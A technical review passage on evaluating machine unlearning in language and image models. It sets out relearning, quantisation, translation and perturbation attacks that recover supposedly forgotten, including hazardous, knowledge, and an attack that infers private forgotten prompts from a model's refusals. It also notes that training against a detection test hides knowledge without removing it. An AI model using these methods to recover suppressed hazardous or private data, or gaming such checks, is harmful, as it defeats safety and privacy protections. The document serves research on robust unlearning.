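Filtering requires a new pretraining run. Lee and colleagues instead propose distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. When the new model started from random weights, it acquired the wanted abilities but not the suppressed ones. This makes sense because the new model doesn't inherit weights that might still store the forgotten knowledge.

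Their practical version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from a copy of the unlearned model with partly randomised weights and trains it to imitate the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues report that this also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues note that the distillation experiments covered models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps, so they don't show that distillation protects as well as filtering in larger models or against longer attacks.

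### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean only that the tester chose the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded the best result from six passes through the training data. For RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, they searched more widely and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Taking the best of many results also tends to inflate the measured accuracy, so the tester should search just as widely when attacking the never-taught model.

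A model can appear to resist relearning because unlearning damaged its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions, while models whose general behaviour had already collapsed regained little. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in image generators that had unlearned nudity. After training on a few images, the share of test prompts that produced nude images rose from 20% to 68% for one unlearning method. It stayed at zero for another method, but that model produced much less realistic images of everything else.

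A relearning attack could miss hidden knowledge even when the model is in good condition. Deeb and Roger expect their attack to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. A set-based test might still work, since tolerance sets in the layers below the blocks could still group people by city.

Results can also depend on the data. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compared relearning in unlearned image generators with relearning in models retrained without the forgotten class. Their unlearned model regained the class more slowly than the retrained one on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but faster on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. They concluded from the CelebA result that the model still encoded the forgotten faces, which a developer testing the method only on digits would have missed.

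## Evaluations that passed models which still held the information

Several published evaluations have passed unlearned models that still held information they were supposed to have lost. Each tested one way of reaching the information but not another that still worked. None of these studies ran a set-based test, so we can only infer whether one would have caught the failure.

### The Harry Potter books

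In the best-known case, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Meta's language model Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books with about one GPU-hour of training. For each passage, they estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict next, then trained Llama-2 to predict that instead.

They had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 terms from the books with neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded the original model's scores for the next token in the rewritten text. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, to find out which tokens the books make more likely. The new training label was the token with the highest value of

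s_neutral − 5 · max(0, s_books − s_neutral),

where s_neutral is the token's score from the original model on the rewritten text and s_books is its score from the further-trained copy on the real text. After this training, the model continued "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

Eldan and Russinovich also considered giving "Harry" the same embedding as a neutral name such as "Jon", which would have left the model unable to tell them apart. They rejected the idea because someone could get around it by swapping names in the prompt. They wanted the model to forget the link between Harry Potter and magic, and merging two names doesn't break that link.

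Eldan and Russinovich tested the unlearned model by having it continue 300 prompts and using GPT-4 to score how familiar it seemed with the Harry Potter books. The score fell from 0.290 before unlearning to 0.007 after. A few leaks remained, such as the model still supplying "Mudblood", an insult from the books. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their tests might miss adversarial ways of extracting the material, and they released the model so that others could try.

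Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In their own measurements, the unlearned model's familiarity score was 77% lower than the original's. It stayed lower in Spanish and Russian, although the original model was weak in those languages too. But the score rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the score close to the original level.

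A model gets a high familiarity score only if it uses words specific to the books, which the unlearning had taught this model to avoid. Lynch and colleagues therefore also asked it trivia questions. The unlearned model did better than the original on questions with short answers and only a little worse on questions with two options. On easy questions, linear probes identified the correct option from the unlearned model's hidden states as accurately as from the original's.

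The probe result suggests that tolerance sets could have exposed this failure, because states that still separate right options from wrong ones should tend to have neighbours with the same answer. However, a probe can detect a trace that is too faint to show up in a tolerance set. Lynch and colleagues also compared the unlearned model only with the original, so their results don't show how well a Llama-2 trained without the books would have done. Such a model could have learned a good deal about them from film reviews and fan sites. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), which attacks this unlearning method and three others with automatically generated prompts, includes a control model pretrained without the books.

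### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a finished model, rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that quantisation can undo unlearning. The table shows how closely models reproduced the text of the Harry Potter books in the MUSE benchmark, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Each unlearning method also protects the retain set, either by training on it or by penalising changes to the model's predictions on it.

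| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding can't add the text of a novel to a model, and it hardly changed the retrained model's score, so three of the four unlearned models must have held the text before rounding. After rounding, the fourth scored only slightly above the retrained model.

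Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across both halves of MUSE, such models at full precision kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The two percentages seem to have different baselines. In their example, the share rises from 13% to about 89%, but the 89% matches the table only when the baseline is the original model's score after rounding (75.6 out of 85.3). With the original model's score before rounding as the baseline, it would be 76%.

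Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

so the steps are 16 times wider at 4 bits than at 8. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, because larger changes would damage the model's other abilities. As *QUAIL* (2026) also explains, the original weight and the unlearned one then often round to the same value. If weights are spread evenly within the steps, a change of size δ smaller than Δ has a probability of δ/Δ of altering the rounded value. With a largest weight of 200, the figure Zhang and colleagues use in their illustration, a change of 0.5 alters the rounded value 2% of the time at 4 bits and 32% of the time at 8 bits.

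A set-based test at full precision might have given some warning. Weights this close to the original model's should produce similar states in the lower layers, so the tolerance sets there should still resemble the original ones. A simpler precaution is to run any test at the precision people will use.

Newer methods resist rounding better. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights where even small changes bring the knowledge back. They simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for the forgotten text.

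On questions about forgotten news articles, a model unlearned with NPO and the penalty scored 53.7 after rounding to 4 bits. Wang and colleagues' method reduced this to 29.3, below the rounded retrained model's 36.0. But it also lowered the score on retained articles from 48.8 to 31.6, while the retrained model scored 46.5, so some of the reduction on forgotten articles may come from general damage to the model. *KUDA* (2026), whose method unlearns by shifting hidden states, reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) allows a partial recovery on the news questions, from 19.4 to 28.8.

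### Another language

In a 2024 position paper, Thaker and colleagues called benchmarks for language-model unlearning weak measures of progress. *REMIND* cites their critique and objects that common measures depend on the model's responses to exact prompts. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* argues that current measures tend to reflect a model's surface behaviour instead of the information it still holds.

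Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated the TOFU questions into other languages and made Llama 3 forget a tenth of the facts in English. The model then met TOFU's standard for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not carry over consistently to the other languages. Bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the translations in Hindi script and 94.25% of those in Latin letters, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference.

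TOFU measures how strongly a model favours correct answers over wrong ones, then uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1. Any difference from the retrained model, including damage, can make it fail, so failing the standard does not mean that the model gave the forgotten answers in Hindi.

In Lizzo and Heck's English results, gradient ascent destroyed Llama 3's general abilities, yet the resulting model's p-value was about 10⁻²², even lower than the 10⁻¹⁵ of the model that had forgotten nothing. The Hindi failure could therefore result from both surviving facts and damage to the model's Hindi.

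There is some evidence that facts survive unlearning. When Lizzo and Heck removed the part of the weights that the languages share, the model forgot the information in all of them. Removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. Part of how the model gets from a question to its answer therefore seems to be specific to each language.

A set-based test limited to English sentences would have missed the problem, because it could show that English questions about an author no longer group by birthplace but not whether Hindi questions still do. A test that included Hindi questions could be more informative than TOFU's standard, because damage is unlikely to produce states that still group by the correct answer.

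### Slightly altered images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested image classifiers on forgotten images with changes too small to see. For a forgotten image with the correct label y, they generate random altered copies x′ within a distance τ of the original and calculate

r = P(unlearned network labels x′ as y) / P(retrained network labels x′ as y).

If the unlearned network recognises 80 out of 100 copies and the retrained network recognises 60, r is 1.33. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it when τ was about 0.03. Testing only the unaltered images would not have detected it.

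Retrained networks also differ from one another, so some of the 7% could be ordinary variation between random seeds.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem that they describe as showing such disagreement to be inevitable. It assumes that the unlearned and retrained networks satisfy a standard privacy guarantee, with parameters ε and δ limiting how much their distributions differ, and that they disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. The probability that they disagree about an image, or about some altered copy within τ of it, is then at least

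(2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))) · (1 − a term that vanishes as the number of pixels grows).

The first factor does not grow with the number of pixels, and δ is normally tiny. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem guarantees a probability of only about 0.003%. It also covers disagreement in either direction, including images that only the retrained network recognises. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

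The proposed remedy, RURK, trains the network to misclassify the altered copies too. On CIFAR-10, the network then needed more than 30 passes through the forgotten images to relearn them, compared with about 17 for the retrained network, so RURK probably overcorrected.

Hsu and colleagues start with inputs that look alike, whereas a set-based test starts with a hidden state. Such a test could check whether altered copies of a forgotten image still fall among images of its class more often than in a retrained network, but only if the tester includes those copies in the list of inputs.

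Pawelczyk and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training data and check whether unlearning removes the trace it leaves in the model. Hsu and colleagues report that Pawelczyk's group found that poisoned training data can prevent complete forgetting. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the group had particular difficulty with strong poisons such as Witches' Brew, which makes a model misclassify a chosen image.

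A set-based test would probably miss a trace of planted noise, because the trace need not change which inputs the model groups together. A tester who compared groupings by birthplace or topic could find that they matched the retrained model's perfectly, even though the trace remained.

### The loss around a forgotten sentence

Among methods that only query a model, REMIND comes closest to a set-based test. It compares the model's prediction loss on a sentence with its loss on 15 slight variations of that sentence. To create each variation, it replaces each token with a probability of 0.3, choosing the replacement from the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings.

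The method then computes 14 features of these losses, such as their average and variance and how steeply the loss changes as the sentence changes. A simple classifier uses the features to label the sentence as forgotten, retained or held out (in neither set). The loss tends to change very little between variations of a forgotten sentence, and more between variations of other sentences.

The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.83 across the three labels, compared with 0.62 for the best existing measure. On reworded sentences, the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. The average hides large differences, shown in this table of scores for distinguishing forgotten sentences from all others. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

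| Benchmark | Unlearning method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | ELM | 0.999 |
| WMDP | RMU | 0.944 |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 0.847 |
| MUSE, news | SimNPO | 0.828 |
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | SimNPO | 0.753 |
| MUSE, books | SimNPO | 0.565 |
| TOFU, 5% forgotten | SimNPO | 0.543 |

The high scores on WMDP may have little to do with forgetting. WMDP has no held-out texts, so the experiments used its test set instead. As a result, the three groups contain different kinds of writing, which a classifier could separate by style or subject. Running the same classifier on the models before unlearning would show how much these differences contribute to the scores, but *REMIND* does not include those results.

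The connection with tolerance sets is that a flat region is a set of inputs with nearly the same loss. If ℓ(x) is the loss on sentence x, the set is

{ x′ : |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ ε }.

When an unlearning method pushes many states towards one vector, as RMU does, the later layers receive almost the same input for every variation, so the loss should be almost the same too. But similar losses do not imply similar states, because the loss is a single number for a whole sentence and the model can compute very different states for two sentences with the same loss. A model that suppresses an answer only in its last layers could therefore have almost the same loss for every variation while the states in its earlier layers still hold the answer.

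A flat region also may not be evidence of leftover memory. A model that had never seen the sentence should respond to it as it would to a held-out one, so a classifier that succeeds has found a mark left by the unlearning. That mark can exist whether or not the model retains the content. The classifier learns to recognise it from up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark, so an outsider would need to know some of the forgotten sentences before training it.

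### Refusals that reveal what the model forgot

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, found that outsiders can use the traces unlearning leaves in a model to identify forgotten prompts, even without any forgotten examples. After unlearning, a model often refuses questions about the forgotten material or says it doesn't know the answer. If it answers most questions about most people but refuses a few about one person, Ana, the refusals reveal which questions someone wanted it to forget. Unlearning has merged these prompts into a group that gets the same kind of reply, and an outsider can work out which prompts belong to it.

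Benchmarks had rarely tested for this risk. According to Mou's student report at Stanford, Thaker and colleagues objected, among other things, that benchmarks assume an attacker already knows what the developer removed. The attacker in Au and colleagues' study has only some retained prompts and the model's written replies.

The experiments tested NPO, DPO and LUNAR on three language models and three benchmarks of invented facts. DPO trains a model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the forgotten answer, and LUNAR moves the hidden states of prompts about forgotten facts towards those of questions the model can't answer. When the developer had removed facts about one person, or about one pair of companies, the attack identified the target in every run. With two forgotten people, it always ranked both above everyone else but sometimes gave the wrong number of forgotten people.

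The attack then reconstructed the forgotten prompts. In the table, recall is the share of forgotten prompts that it recovered, and precision is the share of reconstructed prompts that were in the forget set. The last column gives the share of words in the forgotten answers that the model still produced, from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | Recall | Precision | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
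| DPO, average | 96.6% | 58.6% | 0.227 |
| NPO, average | 94.3% | 53.0% | 0.041 |
| LUNAR, average | 78.0% | 79.9% | 0.124 |
| NPO on PISTOL | 96.1% | 58.5% | 0.000 |

On PISTOL, the benchmark with pairs of companies, NPO left no trace of the answers in the model's replies, yet the attack recovered 96.1% of the forgotten prompts. On average, NPO hid the answers best of the three methods, but the forgotten prompts were almost as easy to recover as with DPO. An evaluation that checked only for the answers would have rated NPO highly.

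The 96.1% refers to matching topics, not exact questions. A language model compared each reconstructed prompt with the real ones and counted two prompts as a match if they were about the same subject and topic. By this rule, a question about someone's date of birth matches one about whether any record of the birth exists. About four in ten of the reconstructed prompts had no match in the forget set.

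Identifying the companies probably accounts for much of the recall. PISTOL has only 34 question patterns, which the attacker can take from the retained prompts. Anyone who knew the two companies could cover most of the forgotten topics by asking all 34 questions.

The model had not necessarily lost the answers that were missing from its replies. On PISTOL, it still gave the forgotten answers an average likelihood of 0.507 after NPO. This likelihood suggests that NPO mainly suppressed the answers, though Au and colleagues' attack doesn't use it.

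A model's refusal to answer a question can reveal private information. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses to discuss HIV treatment for that patient but answers normally for others, the refusal suggests the connection it was supposed to hide. Similarly, someone who asks a developer to remove an old conviction may draw attention to it. The person may also want to keep the request private, but it is easy to guess if the model answers every other question about them.

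Refusals can also cast suspicion on people who never asked to be forgotten. On PISTOL, models often refused questions about other pairs that included one of the two forgotten companies. Asking every possible question and ranking the pairs by refusals still picked the wrong pair in 11% of runs. Making a model refuse more widely might hide the real target a little better, but it would cast suspicion on more people and make the model less useful.

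Au and colleagues propose that outsiders should be unable to tell from a model's outputs whether a question lies inside the forgotten region. This is close to requiring that an unlearned model group inputs as the retrained reference does. It is also a reason not to reward merging for its own sake, since the attack searches for groups of prompts that all produce nearly the same state and therefore the same refusal.

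The main results do not include a retrained model. Such a model might also answer "I don't know" about Ana while answering questions about people it was trained on, so running the attack on it would show how much of the signal comes from unlearning. The benchmarks also make the search easier than it would be in practice, because they have between 24 and 223 candidate names and the forgotten names also appear in the retained prompts. A commercial model would have far more candidate names, and it refuses questions for many reasons other than unlearning.

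### Inputs nobody thought to include

Like all these evaluations, a set-based test covers only the inputs someone thought to include. Suppose a model still reveals a supposedly forgotten fact for 1% of the wordings an attacker might use. If a tester draws 300 wordings at random from the same pool, the probability of missing every one that works is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if all the wordings that work are in Hindi and the tester draws only English ones, the tester will miss them all, no matter how many they try.

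Reading hidden states reduces the problem a little, because the tester doesn't need the model to say the answer. A prompt that mentions Ana might produce a state close to those produced by prompts about other people from Rome, even if the model refuses every question about where she was born. But this works only if the model computes the city for that prompt. If it does so only for questions in Hindi, an English prompt's state won't contain the city, and a decoder trained on English text is unlikely to propose the Hindi question that would reveal it.

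## Testing the tests on models whose internal state is known

Nobody knew for certain what those unlearned models still held, so whether a set-based test would have caught the failures is partly guesswork. Researchers can judge a test more fairly on models whose contents they already know. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 language models on material that included TOFU's forget set and 30 on similar material without it. They checked how well 12 common measures separated the two groups. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

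However, neither group contains suppressed models. A measure could perfectly separate taught models from never-taught ones and still miss knowledge that remains in a model but doesn't appear in its outputs.

### Taught, never-taught and suppressed models

Kaleem added the missing group. The 156 invented people include 48 to be forgotten, 60 to be kept, and 48 whom no model learns about. The last 48 serve as controls for general damage. Each person's birth city is a single token.

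The taught model correctly answers every question about the 48 forget people. Kaleem trained three never-taught models with different random seeds, and they get 2% to 6% of these questions right.

Kaleem made the suppressed models by running NPO on the taught model and updating only its upper layers. The lowest 9 or 11 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small stayed frozen, as did the lowest 21 or 27 of the 28 in Qwen3-0.6B. The frozen layers therefore still produce the same hidden states as they did in the taught model.

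Unlearning that goes further also does more damage, so Kaleem matched the models by comparing each at its earliest checkpoint with at most 15% accuracy on the forget questions, at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on the retained questions, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) at most 1.2 times the taught model's.

The suppressed models reached the matched point easily, but ordinary unlearning methods had difficulty reaching it. Gradient difference never reached it on either model, and RMU did so only on Qwen3, just inside the limits. On GPT-2, two of three NPO runs succeeded. On Qwen3, NPO qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 following the first attempt, although one of the three later runs also met the original limit.

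### AUROC and the logit lens

Each test gives every forget person a score, such as how well a probe identifies their city. Here AUROC compares the scores from a model M with those from a never-taught model N:

AUROC = P(s_M > s_N) + ½ · P(s_M = s_N),

where s_M and s_N are the scores of two people drawn at random, one from each model. At 0.5, the test can't separate the models, and a value near 0 means that M's scores are lower.

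With 48 people per model, chance alone gives AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.06. When Kaleem compared the other two never-taught models with the first, most values fell between 0.44 and 0.56, as expected from chance. Qwen3's log-probabilities for the correct answer were noisier.

The logit lens, as described earlier, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. If h_l is the state after layer l, the lens gives token v the log-probability

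log p_l(v) = log softmax(U · norm(h_l))_v,

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and U is its output matrix. The lens has no trained parts, so it can't memorise anyone's city. But it assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer, and unlearning can break that assumption.

In the suppressed models, the lens gave the correct city the same probability as in the taught model at every frozen layer. The answer disappeared only in the trained layers at the top.

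### Which tests detected suppression

Question-and-answer tests barely separated the suppressed models from the never-taught model. AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on the training wordings and 0.51 to 0.58 on new wordings.

The first of these results follows partly from the matched point. If each person is scored only as right or wrong, AUROC equals ½ + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the two models' accuracies. Because p is at most 15% and q is at least 2%, AUROC can't exceed 0.565. The result on new wordings is more informative because Kaleem did not use it to select the models.

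The internal tests did much better. The table gives AUROC against the never-taught model, with the range where there were several runs.

| Test | Suppressed, both models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest middle layer | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

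All three tests meet the basic requirement of detecting knowledge that is certainly present, but they disagree about models unlearned in the ordinary way. Kaleem concludes that NPO and RMU reduce probe results to the never-taught level but leave the facts much easier to relearn. The GPT-2 figures for probes on NPO cover every layer Kaleem probed.

The evidence for this is strong for RMU on Qwen3, where the probe scored 0.50 and relearning scored 0.82, although it comes from one run. It is weaker for NPO on Qwen3, where the two ranges in the table overlap almost completely. The disagreement appears only after Kaleem rescales the scores so that 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the taught one. NPO then scores 0.01 to 0.11 on probes three quarters of the way up the network and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning.

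Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable when the taught and never-taught models barely differ. The difference may well be small for relearning, because the taught model already knows the answers and has little to gain from further training. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much the result would vary with the seed.

Probes and relearning tests can give different results without either being wrong. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to those of the taught model even after the city can no longer be linearly decoded from the states.

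The logit lens showed that RMU left a partial trace of the city in the middle layers, while NPO pushed the city below the never-taught level throughout the upper half of the network.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in 398 publicly available models that had unlearned authors from TOFU. They used a variant of the logit lens that first multiplies the hidden state by an average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform it. They asked each model questions about a forgotten author without naming the author, and checked whether any part of the name appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens in the middle and later layers. On a scale where 0 is the never-taught model and 1 is the original, the median score was 0.00 for NPO, 0.88 for RMU and 0.69 across all the models.

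These scores also partly predicted relearning. Models with higher scores took fewer training steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But the score set in advance did no better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return (AUROC 0.504). An internal test may therefore be a reasonable way to compare whole models even when it can't certify that a particular fact is gone.

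### Forgotten answers become too unlikely

There is no reason to expect a model that never learned where Ana was born to assign Rome a lower probability than other cities, but the unlearned models did. In GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, or roughly 1 in 8,000. The two suppressed models averaged −46 and −28, and the NPO models averaged −33 and −36. AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model on both architectures.

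Some of this is general damage, which Kaleem measured using the people no model had learned about. The table shows how far each model's log-probability for the correct city fell below the never-taught model's.

| Model | Drop for control people | Extra drop for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, 11 layers frozen | 14.1 nats | 22.7 nats |
| GPT-2, suppressed, 9 layers frozen | 10.0 nats | 8.6 nats |
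| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 nats | 7.8–9.7 nats |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 13.4–21.4 nats | 38.8–44.3 nats |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 nats | 13.2–31.5 nats |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 nats | 6.7 nats |

This is the easiest of Kaleem's tests to run, because it needs only the probability of the answer and a never-taught model for comparison. It also flagged every unlearned model, including those that passed the probes. But it shows that someone lowered the answer's probability, which could be true even of a model that has completely lost the fact.

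Kaleem presents the finding as the same effect as Yang and Yeung's 2.82-nat gap, but the two run in opposite directions. Yang and Yeung's candidates still gave the forgotten answers too much probability.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes deliberately widening the measurable difference between forgotten and retained examples so that users can verify a deletion, then hiding that difference from the model's ordinary outputs to protect privacy. This difference could prove that the developer did something to the right examples, but not that the model no longer held them.

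### Distance is a poor guide

An unpublished earlier version of Kaleem's study measured how far hidden states had moved from the taught model's. It counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the states for those facts had moved at least 1.5 times as far as the states for the control people.

The rule gave wrong results on cases with known answers. Kaleem applied LEACE, a formula that erases everything a linear probe can find, to the taught GPT-2 model. The ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected a change that had certainly removed the linear trace. It would also have rejected the never-taught model, which scored 1.02 to 1.26. On Qwen3, the rule accepted the last layer of a suppressed model whose lower 27 layers had not changed.

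As with the earlier shift of all four people by (6.5, 9), how far the states move doesn't show whether they still differ by city.

### How a set-based test would probably do

Nobody has run a set-based test on Kaleem's models, so its performance is a matter of inference. The frozen layers are the easiest case. If the suppressed model and the taught model give every input the same state at layer l, then

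B_suppressed(z_q, ε) = B_taught(z_q, ε)

for any distance measure, threshold and list of inputs. Any score calculated from these sets must be the same for both models. A test that detects the birthplaces in the taught model at that layer will therefore detect them in the suppressed model, however well the outputs hide them.

This guarantee holds only if the taught model's sets group people by city at that layer. Kaleem notes that the city becomes linearly readable in GPT-2 at around layer 9, close to where the frozen part ends in one of the two suppressed models. At earlier layers, the model may hold the fact only as a rule for computing the city later, and neither sets nor probes would show it. A tester should look for layers where the taught model passes this check before examining the unlearned model.

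The test could miss knowledge in the top layers of a suppressed model, as in the example of the four people. Kaleem's probes still found a trace of it in the last layer, but the trace may be too weak to affect tolerance sets.

For NPO and RMU, a set-based test might well agree with the probes, because both read only the current hidden states. If a probe trained on other people can't recover Ana's city, her nearest neighbours are less likely to come from Rome, although a nonlinear pattern could still group her with people who do. The result for RMU on Qwen3 is harder to predict, because the logit lens showed a trace of the city in the middle layers, and a set-based test there might also detect it.

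The list of inputs should include only the 108 people the taught model learned about. There is no reason to expect any model to group the other 48 by city, so including them would only dilute the score. With nine people per city and the person under study removed, chance is 8/107, or 7.5%.

Set-up errors matter too. Kaleem's pipeline once padded short prompts to the same length, which made GPT-2 process them at the wrong positions. For one prompt, the taught model gave the right answer a probability of about 2% when the prompt was in a padded batch and 99.9% when it was run alone. The same mistake could produce tolerance sets that group prompts by their padding.

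Evidence on similar measures is mixed. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* compares 20 measures on 30 taught and 30 never-taught models, following the design of Dorna and colleagues. The measure closest to a set-based test, centred kernel alignment, separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens, probably because learning about a few authors changes the overall pattern of similarities very little. Tolerance sets based on the whole state could have the same weakness.

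The best measure, at 0.971, was the paper's own, which places hidden states from one model into another. First, it puts the retrained model's state at layer l into the original model and records the drop in the correct answer's log-probability, Δ₁. Then it does the same with the unlearned model's state and records the drop Δ₂. The score for one fact is

Σ_l Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ_l Δ₁,

summed over the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means that the original model can still use everything in the unlearned state, and 1 means that the unlearned state helps no more than the retrained model's does.

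In one example, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, but the patching score was only 0.209. Unlearning had changed the form of the states enough to make the lens score misleading, but the original model's later layers could still use them. A set-based test would have an advantage here if the change was only a shift or rotation shared by all the states.

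In image classifiers, comparing neighbours worked better. Zhou and colleagues tested their verifier on cases where they knew whether anyone had carried out the requested unlearning. Of the four measures, their measure of changed neighbours was the best on its own. It was correct 91.6% of the time for whole classes and 84.8% for individual images, compared with 99.1% and 95.7% for the full verifier.

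The experiments included a deceptive case in which the network was trained further on the images it was supposed to forget, with the correct labels. This changes the hidden states but strengthens the knowledge. The full verifier rejected 96.8% of these networks when the target was a class and 92.9% when it was individual images. However, the known answer in these experiments is whether an unlearning method ran, so a method that left the knowledge in place still counts as a success.

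A developer should also avoid training a model to pass the test. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for high scores on their lens, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55. But the share of forgotten answers that came back after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%, so the penalty had made the knowledge harder for the lens to detect without removing it. A penalty on the number of same-city neighbours could have a similar effect.

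*The Geometry of Ignorance* instead tests its internal measure against attacks, because it considers a model trained without the concept too expensive to produce. Prompts containing helpful examples recovered less forgotten knowledge from models with more scattered activations (rank correlation −0.51), but the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. Recovery under one attack is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what a model contains. Small models trained on invented facts make it practical to know this, though they may not behave like large models that learned their facts in pretraining.

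### When the retrained model fails

Yang and Yeung tested the criteria for successful unlearning as well as the methods. They used nine base models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and five random seeds for each, giving 45 cells. In each cell, they taught a model four invented facts to be forgotten and four to be kept, and trained a matching model without the four to be forgotten. They produced 820 unlearned candidates across all cells.

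A common criterion is that a candidate should give nearly the same predictions as the retrained model on the wordings used in training. The candidates that met it were the ones whose loss on new wordings was 2.82 nats too low, which means they gave the forgotten answers about 17 times the probability that a model never taught the facts would. The criterion therefore favoured candidates that had learned to suppress the facts only on the training wordings.

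Yang and Yeung had also defined a stricter, three-part certificate. The forgotten facts had to look no more familiar than facts the model had never seen. The loss on retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. Retraining the candidate on the forgotten facts had to bring it back to within a divergence of 0.5 from the taught model.

The retrained models passed the first part in 43 of 45 cells, the second in 11, and the third in 7. They passed all three in only one cell. The thresholds were at fault, because even the taught model met the limit for retained facts in only 4 cells. Even when Yang and Yeung trained it again on facts it already knew, it drifted too far from its starting point in 31 cells.

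A set-based test could easily repeat this mistake, so the tester should run the whole procedure on the taught and retrained models before setting a pass mark.

### How much retrained models differ

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with limits relative to the retrained model. To decide how close a candidate had to be to that model, they retrained three times in one cell from each of the five model families. At the 90th percentile, the loss on a forgotten fact differed between retrainings by 0.82 nats in the most consistent family and 2.92 nats in the least consistent.

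With these limits, 38 of the 820 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the largest variation between retrainings and therefore the most lenient limit. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's limit to all candidates, only four passed. Large variation can thus make weak evidence look like success, and three retrainings are too few to measure the variation well.

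Comparing the forgotten facts with facts that no model was trained on can replace comparison with a retrained model when the forgotten facts are invented and nothing else in the training data reveals them. This fails on TOFU. The retrained model's loss there was about 8 nats on unfamiliar questions but only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, because the style of the other authors' answers makes the forgotten ones easier to predict. All 16 candidates failed in each of three runs when judged by the unfamiliar questions.

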